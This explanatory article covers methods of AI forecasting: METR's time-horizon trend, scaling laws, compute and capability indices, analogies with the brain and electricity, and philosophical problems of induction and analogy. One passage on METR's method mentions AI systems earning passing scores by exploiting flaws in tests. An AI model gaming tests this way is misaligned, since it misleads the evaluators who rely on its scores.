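# Extrapolating AI's Own Measured Trends and Reasoning by Analogy from Other Domains

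## Two ways of predicting AI

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. The field is young and has no agreed method, but forecasters mostly work in one of two ways. They extrapolate trends that researchers have measured in AI systems for years, or they reason by analogy from something else, such as the human brain, the evolution of intelligence or the spread of electricity.

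One widely used trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR finds out how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and calculates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put the horizon of the best systems of early 2025 at around 50 minutes, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR updated the trend line on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working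 week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 100-fold in two years, from 40 hours to 4,000, or two years of one person's full-time work. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it reaches about 430 hours, or eleven weeks of work. Forecasters who agree that the trend will continue can therefore make very different predictions, depending on which part of it they extrapolate.

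A forecaster can also reason by analogy with the brain, without using AI's measured trends. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a newsletter piece for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) treats the brain as proof that human abilities need no more computation than the brain uses. He uses an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so their brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations by then. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023. Erdil concludes that AI developers still lack a learning procedure as good as the brain's.

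Evolution found a procedure that produces human-level intelligence, and physical limits imply that its search took fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil guesses that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in all. He assumes that the computation needed to find a good enough procedure is equally likely to fall at any power of ten in between. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen or so remaining powers, which gives a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by then. He halves this because the model itself may be wrong. The same reasoning over two years covers about one power of ten and gives about 7 percent before the halving. He thinks the true chance is higher, since developers can make up for a poor procedure with extra computation, but he can't say by how much. The result depends on the even spread, which he adopts as a cautious default without support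 from biology.

The analogy with electricity gives a different prediction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. It cites work on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. If AI follows the same course, the economy will change little in two years. The review also gives reasons to doubt the analogy: software spreads almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

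These answers are hard to compare because one is a task length, one is a probability, and one concerns how people use AI systems rather than what the systems can do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### Terms

*Induction* is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. Someone who has picked twenty sour apples from a tree expects the next one to be sour.

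*Trend extrapolation* is a kind of induction in which a forecaster predicts a quantity's future values by continuing the pattern of its past ones. Holden Karnofsky's post *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*, on his blog Cold Takes, gives the example of predicting when world population will reach 10 billion by continuing its long-running growth. Karnofsky considers this one of the better ways to forecast, but AI powerful enough to transform society doesn't feel to him like something the world is "trending toward" from year to year.

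*Analogy* is inferring that one thing has a feature because a similar thing has it. A toxicologist who sees a solvent damage rats' livers suspects it will damage human livers too.

A *reference class* is a set of past cases whose frequencies a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of a new case. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of estimating how long a team will need to design a curriculum by looking up how long earlier teams took, leaving aside the details of this team's plan. An AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, advises forecasters to average three to five similar historical cases, which should be "meaningfully analogous" but needn't come from the same category. Reasoning from a reference class is plain induction when the cases are uniform, like the earlier curricula, and becomes more like analogy as they grow more varied.

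A group is uniform enough to predict from if it is a *kind*, meaning its members are alike enough that people can expect what they learn about some to hold for the rest. Gold is a kind because a jeweller who knows the melting point of a few pure samples knows it for every other pure sample. The objects on the jeweller's bench are not a kind, because what is true of some may not be true of the others.

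A *paradigm* is the dominant way of doing something at a given time. Photographers, for example, used film for about a century, then switched to digital sensors. In AI, the word refers to how most systems are built.

### How developers build and test AI systems

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. During training, the program processes data such as text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the program's errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For the leading models, it has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Two more years at that pace would multiply it by 16 to 36.

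Developers and outside researchers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020, and several models scored above 86 percent by 2024. Human experts score about 90 percent. A test with a maximum score soon stops showing progress. The time horizon has no fixed maximum, which is part of its appeal, though researchers do run out of tasks hard enough to measure it. The next section explains how researchers compute each trend.

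The paradigm has changed several times. For decades programmers wrote explicit rules, and in 2013 Frey and Osborne, whose influential economics paper Erdil quotes, still assumed that what computers could do would depend on programmers' ability to write such rules. But from 2012 to 2019 the field mostly used supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Models that learn from enormous quantities of unlabelled data came next and led to the chatbots and image generators known as generative AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward and suits coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers.

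### The appeal of AI's own record

Trend extrapolation is attractive because its evidence is about AI itself. Anyone who argues from the brain has to explain why silicon and neurons are alike in the respect that matters, and anyone who argues from electricity has to explain why software will spread the way electric motors spread through factories. Someone who extends METR's trend line seems not to need such an explanation. Sarma and colleagues count the method's reliance on observable data as a strength, and they say historical analogies have limited value because nothing like human-level AI has existed before.

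If nothing like future AI has existed before, then today's systems aren't like it either. Every point on the chart measures a particular system that developers built by a particular method. The systems of two years from now will be different, and they may not be the same kind of thing that METR measured. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects the comparisons that people use when they think about the effects of superhuman AI, and finds human intelligence, corporations and, increasingly, the most advanced current AI systems. Present-day AI is therefore one more thing to compare future AI with. It may be a much closer comparison than a corporation, but a forecaster who uses it still has to explain why it is close enough.

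### Leaving the range and leaving the kind

Much of the argument about AI trends conflates predicting a quantity beyond its observed range with generalizing to a different kind of system from the one observed. A forecaster can do either without the other.

A student hangs weights of one to five kilograms on a steel spring and finds that each kilogram stretches it by a centimetre. If she predicts that seven kilograms will stretch it by seven centimetres, she is going beyond the loads she tried, but with the same spring. If she uses her figure to predict how far a rubber band will stretch under three kilograms, the load is within her range but the object is different. These predictions can fail for different reasons. The spring may deform permanently somewhere between five and seven kilograms, and she can't find out where from measurements below five. The rubber band may never have followed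 her rule. Going beyond the measured range sometimes changes the object too. If someone measures how water expands between 20 and 90 degrees Celsius and projects the curve to 110, the water will ordinarily have turned to steam by that temperature.

The two-year forecast from METR's line goes beyond the range of measured task lengths, since it runs from tasks of one working week to tasks of about two working years. Researchers can narrow that gap with more measurements. The November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, so researchers have now measured some lengths that forecasters could once only project. Whether the forecast also covers a different kind of system from those measured depends on how developers build the systems of 2028 and on how large a change in method has to be before it matters.

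*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) splits the rise in AI capabilities into a component for base models and a component for reasoning, each of which speeds up and then levels off, whereas METR fits a single exponential. In the paper's fit, the base component began to slow just after o1-preview appeared, and reasoning supplied most of the gains that followed. The paper projected that the reasoning component would also start to slow in the near future. The forecast then depends on whether developers will find another advance as large as reasoning. With few models to work with, the paper judged its curves by how well they matched the data used to fit them, which is a weak test, and METR's newer measurements show no slowdown yet. Still, a forecaster who extends the single exponential is assuming either that the present method can keep producing gains at the same rate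 or that a new one will arrive in time to continue the trend.

Some forecasts extend a measured trend and acknowledge what the method leaves out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, and extends that trend to a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. The paper warns that this projection does not account for whatever drives the trend, so something could slow it, and describes the arrival of reasoning models as a paradigm shift.

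The type of task also matters. In a 2025 paper, METR predicted that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month, if its results carried over to real software work. The new update includes some tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system can thus improve greatly at checkable tasks while remaining much less capable at work that calls for judgment.

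The writer Ramez Naam makes the sharpest version of this complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI, and concludes that the models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend line using a general capability score are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist already familiar with the work may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a gap of three or four times on his figures, and he had already raised OpenAI's number to allow for faulty tools and unclear or impossible tasks.

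A related objection is that it can be unclear what a value on a chart means. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, uses the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Anyone can project perplexity forward, but nobody can say in advance which value corresponds to which strength at chess. The time horizon partly answers this objection because its unit is human working time, which people understand, but it still depends on which tasks were selected.

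### Who relies on which

METR and Epoch AI are the main organisations that track trends in AI and extrapolate them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, calls METR's trend "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation", despite its flaws. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople post the chart constantly. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI risk.

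Erdil says that economists tend to prefer extrapolating from what AI has done so far, while AI researchers and futurists have often reasoned by analogy with the brain. He argues that extrapolation is often better at predicting the pace of progress on tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level, and that the brain analogy is much better for tasks they cannot do at all. Comparing AI to electricity appeals most to people who expect AI to change the economy slowly, whatever they think of its abilities.

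Many forecasts combine the two methods. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, extended the trend in the price and speed of computer chips until machines would match it, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, the most influential forecast of this kind, also took its target from biology and its dates from trends in computing. Its median estimate was around 2050.

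## What the trend lines measure

Kurzweil and Cotra both needed a trend in computing because a biological target does not by itself give a date. Forecasters can now follow the fall in a model's errors as developers train it with more computation, the growth of that computation, an overall test score, or METR's time horizon. The charts look similar, with dots along a straight line, but their axes measure different things.

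Most of these charts use a logarithmic scale, on which each step along the axis multiplies a quantity by the same factor instead of adding the same amount. A quantity that doubles every year therefore appears as a straight line.

### Scaling laws

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers score its predictions with the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many models, each trained with a different amount of computation. They plot loss against training compute, both on logarithmic scales.

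Kaplan and colleagues (2020), working mostly at OpenAI, published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that, if developers divide the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the loss follows a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The curve is smooth but very shallow. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan's team saw no departure from the curve in their data, though they expected the loss to level off eventually, since no model can predict human writing perfectly.

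They also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and only a little on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, disagreed. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the two:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must train a larger model on less text.

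DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.99. The team then used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, and many developers adopted its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

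Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a figure and found that the published constants fit it poorly. The published margins of error were also implausibly small, because achieving them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500. The corrected formula still supported the 20-to-1 ratio. Both laws cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they leave out the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress.

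A scaling law plots loss against compute, so it gives no dates by itself. If compute grows fivefold a year, Kaplan's exponent implies that the loss falls by about 8 percent a year, but the timing comes entirely from the assumed growth in compute. A developer can also plot its progress at predicting text directly against time. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time and has proposed using the measure to pace AI development. A forecaster can extend such a chart to a future date, but its slope combines growth in compute with improvements in method, which a scaling law keeps separate.

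### Training compute

A chart of training compute plots the number of operations used to train each model, on a logarithmic scale, against the model's release date. Epoch AI maintains the best-known public dataset. Developers rarely announce how many operations they used, so Epoch's researchers usually estimate the number from other public information.

If researchers know the size of the model and the amount of text, they can count the operations. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it, hence the 6 in 6 × N × D. Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's figure.

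Researchers who know only the hardware estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the length of the training run, and the fraction of top speed the chips reached. OpenAI disclosed none of this for GPT-4, but leaked reports described about 25,000 chips running for a little over three months at roughly a third of their top speed. Each chip could perform 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which gives a total of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

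The fraction of their top speed that the chips reach is often a guess. But when compute is growing fivefold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves a point by only about five months. Errors like that scatter the points around the line and barely change its slope, unless they grow steadily in one direction.

In 2024 Sevilla and Roldán, of Epoch AI, found that the compute used to train the largest models had grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Sarma and colleagues give a slightly wider range of fourfold to sixfold a year. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that developers can keep paying for this growth and finding enough chips and electricity.

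The line is less certain at its recent end. Epoch put xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish the model sizes, amounts of text or hardware details that an estimate needs, and no comparable public figures exist. Extending the line from Grok 4 to November 2026 gives 3 to 4 × 10²⁷, but that is a forecast, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

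METR, an outside group, has seen some of the missing data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to information on training and compute. Anthropic then kept most of the evidence METR considered most useful out of the published report, saying it could help other developers move faster.

### Capability indices

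Any single benchmark soon stops showing progress, and every model from 2020 would have scored zero on a benchmark hard enough for today's models. A capability index therefore combines many tests into one score per model, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test.

The method resembles item response theory, which statisticians developed for exams. Suppose one pupil scores 70 percent on an easy exam and another scores 60 percent on a hard one. Nobody can tell from those marks alone who is better. But if enough other pupils have taken both exams, a statistician can estimate how much harder the second one is and place all the pupils on one scale.

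Ho and colleagues applied this idea to AI models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three results or fewer. They assumed that each score depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope is shallower when the questions vary more in difficulty. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the real scores.

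Many sets of capability and difficulty values fit equally well, because adding the same amount to all of them changes none of the predicted scores. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale. Ho's team set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about ambiguous pronouns, and fixed that test's slope at 1.

On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores on WinoGrande of about 83 percent for GPT-4 and about 93 percent for GPT-5. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26 percent for GPT-4 and 50 percent for GPT-5. The capability gap is the same in both cases, but the score gap is smaller on WinoGrande because both models are near the top of the test.

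The main assumption is that a single number can describe a model. Ho's team knew this was false but adopted it for simplicity. Claude models, for instance, do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

The fit doesn't use dates. The researchers add them afterwards, plotting the capability of the best models against release date on a linear scale. The points rise roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method doesn't force the line to be straight, so its straightness is more interesting than it would be if the researchers had built time into the formula.

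Ho's team compared the scores with METR's time horizons to give the units some meaning. A model's capability score accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. They put the corresponding doubling time for horizons at about five months, although the calculation in their footnote gives four. Converting their forecast for October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

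The published ECI uses the same method with different units. Epoch finds a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The periods differ, and the models included may too, so the higher figure isn't necessarily evidence of a speed-up. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores, though neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when Epoch's staff tried them on real work.

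### Time horizons

METR's chart also has release dates on the horizontal axis. Its vertical axis shows the time horizon on a logarithmic scale that started at seconds and now reaches days.

To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish the task as fast as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the time testers needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of a new employee's time.

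The tasks have to span a very wide range of difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no existing benchmark was both easy enough to measure GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. METR combined 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds with two sets of longer tasks, including research problems meant to take an expert eight hours. Each task has to be a coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a manager could hand them to a thousand people.

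Each AI system then attempts every task six times, using software that lets it run programs and see the results. METR's staff look for attempts in which the system got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and rescore them. They fit a logistic curve to what remains:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 80 percent.

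Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Putting both values into the formula gives a β of about 0.58, a gentle slope. On that curve, Opus 4.5 has a 43 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task and about a 30 percent chance of completing a 20-hour one. A system with a five-hour horizon can therefore fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones.

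A system with a five-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance of success on every five-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the system works, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

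The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) relaxed that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises as tasks go from two to 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rises about as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

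Finally, METR takes the models that had the longest horizons when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates. The slope gives the doubling time. METR's researchers also tried fitting a straight line to the horizons themselves, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a particular date. Both fitted the 2019–2025 data much worse. They rejected an S-shaped curve because they had seen no slowdown. If researchers fit an S-curve using only data from its lower half, small changes in the data move the predicted ceiling enormously.

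In January 2026 METR replaced its original task set with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. The new set has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had human timings for only five of those 31. The estimated doubling times changed as follows.

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
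| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely tests the new tasks, because METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023 and reused their old values. In the other rows progress looks faster, although most of the models are the same. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. Lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

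The new tasks soon became too easy for the models as well. To estimate a model's horizon precisely, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, and that METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

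Kinniment and colleagues responded in November with the much longer tasks. The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal relays is about 110 days. That is between two figures METR had already found in January, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 3.6-month figure is much shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper, but it doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, close to the January figure for models since 2023.

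The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for the uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale but doesn't change its slope, and so the doubling time stays the same. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

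To use the trend, a forecaster picks a starting horizon h₀ and a doubling time T, and computes the horizon after m months as h₀ × 2^(m/T). With a doubling time of seven months, a 12-hour horizon grows to about 39 hours, or one working week, after 12 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows to about 120 hours, or three working weeks, over the same period.

The two answers differ by a factor of three, but the starting value is uncertain too. Starting from the low and high ends of the interval for Opus 4.6, the seven-month line gives 16 hours and about 217 hours. For roughly the first two years, this uncertainty affects the forecast more than the choice between the two doubling times does. After that the choice of doubling time matters more, and its effect keeps growing.

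### Inputs and outputs

Training compute is an input trend because it tracks something developers put into a model. Spending, chips, data and researchers' working hours are also inputs. The ECI and the time horizon are output trends because they track what finished models can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the same division and places the research process between inputs and outputs. A scaling law describes how one output, the loss, changes with one input, compute.

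Forecasters can often predict inputs some way ahead, because companies order chips and build data centres well before they use them. But a forecaster who knows that developers will use four times as much compute next year still doesn't know what the resulting models will be able to do. Extrapolating an output trend is a more direct way to estimate that, but the trend combines the effects of every cause. If compute growth slowed and better methods made up the difference, the time horizon could keep doubling at the same rate, and the chart wouldn't show the change.

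The two kinds of trend can also diverge. According to Infobae, METR concluded from its work inside Anthropic that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, so a forecaster who watched only compute would have missed the change.

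AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, appear in trends for both outputs and inputs. Their success rate is an output, and OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Spending on agents is an input when researchers use them to build the next models. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62 percent in a month.

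## How extending a trend differs from drawing an analogy

The formula for projecting METR's time horizon needs only a starting value and a doubling time, and both come from measurements of AI systems. Brains, factories and other comparisons don't enter into it. The case for treating this as something other than analogy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The measurements describe AI systems.
2. The forecast concerns AI systems.
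3. Therefore the forecaster doesn't have to assume that different kinds of thing are alike.

The measurements do describe AI systems, though METR's line covers only the best systems of each period and mostly technical tasks.

The second premise is true mainly because of how people use the word "AI". Developers will probably call whatever they build in 2028 AI, but a shared name is a poor reason to expect two things to behave alike. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares inferring that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, and chemists trust the one about bismuth after measuring a few samples. The one about wax is poor because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons.

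Norton concludes that facts about the subject, never the form of the argument, make an induction good. He calls this the material theory of induction and sums it up as "All induction is local." For example, chemists can generalise about bismuth because samples of an element generally share their physical properties. There are exceptions because a few elements, such as sulfur, come in several forms with different melting points.

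If Norton is right, the conclusion about AI doesn't follow from its premises. The forecaster still needs a fact that justifies generalizing from today's AI systems to future ones, as the uniformity of elements justifies generalizing from some samples of bismuth to all of them. There may be no such fact, because "AI", like "wax", may cover things that are too different from each other. The next section covers what would make a future system the same kind of thing as today's.

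The argument also overlooks a difference between trends and melting points. All samples of bismuth have the same melting point, but the systems on METR's chart have very different horizons, from seconds for GPT-2 to days for the latest models. People who extend the line expect the gap in horizon between the systems of 2026 and 2028 to resemble earlier gaps. This requires the causes of the trend, such as spending, chips, data and research labour, to stay similar. On this view, the sample consists of years of progress, and METR has fewer than eight of them.

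### What an analogy has to carry over

Philosophers have tests for whether an argument by analogy is good or bad, and these tests apply to trends too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the standard scheme, which the philosopher Mary Hesse developed in the 1960s using terms from John Maynard Keynes. In an analogy, people use what they know about a source to learn about a target. The known similarities between the two are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers features of the source that the target may or may not share.

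In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and some have moons. Hesse calls these similarities horizontal relations because they run from one planet to another. Reid also needs a vertical relation, a link within the source, Earth, between these features and the one he wants to infer. If turning on an axis and having a moon do nothing to help life arise on Earth, adding more such similarities would not strengthen his argument.

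Hesse held that vertical relations are usually causal. On her account, an analogy is strong when the shared features tend to cause the inferred one, and weak when the differences tend to prevent it. The philosopher Paul Bartha also allows predictive, explanatory, functional and statistical relations. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) gives a short test. The reasoner identifies the critical factors, which are the features essential to the vertical relation in the source. At least one must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to be missing there. If the argument passes, its conclusion is plausible enough to investigate, but Bartha doesn't claim that passing makes it probable.

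A trend forecast fits the same scheme:

| | Systems METR has measured | Systems of late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Neural networks that learn from large amounts of data | Probably the same |
| Differences | Tasks of up to about a working week; people do much of the research | Perhaps tasks of a year or more; AI agents do more of the research |
| Vertical relation | More compute, better methods and more research labour lengthened the horizon | The same causes, with the same effect |
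| Inferred feature | The horizon doubled every few months | It still does |

Reid's contemporaries could look at the other planets through a telescope, but nobody can yet look at the AI systems of 2028, so every entry in the last column is a forecast. Arguing from the brain involves the same difficulty, because that argument is about the same future systems. The advantage of extrapolation is a closer source, since today's neural networks probably have more in common with those of 2028 than a brain does.

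The vertical relation in a trend extrapolation is weaker than the chart suggests. The horizon lengthens because developers spend money and do research, not because time passes, and under Bartha's test the forecaster must separate the effects of the two. If the horizon kept doubling because training compute kept growing, that growth is a critical factor, and a shortage of money or electricity in 2028 would undermine the argument however straight the line had been.

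Precision doesn't separate the two methods either. It is tempting to think that trends produce numbers and analogies produce suggestions, but engineers have an analogy with an equation. Norton's book *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) describes the Reynolds analogy, which links the friction that slows a fluid in a pipe to the heat the fluid loses through the pipe's walls:

f / 8 = St

Here f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Engineers like the equation because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. They have tested it and found that it works roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. A forecaster can't find limits this way, because the future can't be measured yet.

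### Two curves through the same points

Even if the generating process stays much the same, the forecaster still has to decide how the curve continues, because the data don't determine it.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These emeralds fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two claims disagree about every emerald first examined after that date. Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning that observed cases give reason to extend it to unobserved ones. "Grue" isn't projectible, and he called the problem of explaining the difference the new riddle of induction.

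The grue problem also applies to METR's trend line. With a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, one hypothesis is that the horizon keeps doubling at that rate, and another is that it does so until the end of June 2027 and then stays flat. The two hypotheses agree on every measurement METR has made and every one it will make for another seven months, when both put the horizon at about 160 hours. By November 2028, the horizon is about 4,000 hours under the first hypothesis and still 160 under the second.

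Collecting more data before June 2027 doesn't help, and neither does analysing the existing data more cleverly. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

P(steady | data) / P(flat | data) = [P(data | steady) / P(data | flat)] × [P(steady) / P(flat)]

Both hypotheses make the data equally likely, so the middle fraction equals 1. A forecaster who thought steady growth four times as likely as the flat curve before seeing METR's chart should still think so afterwards. Norton uses the same calculation for the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, where the next number is 9 if the rule is odd numbers and 11 if the rule is odd primes (counting 1).

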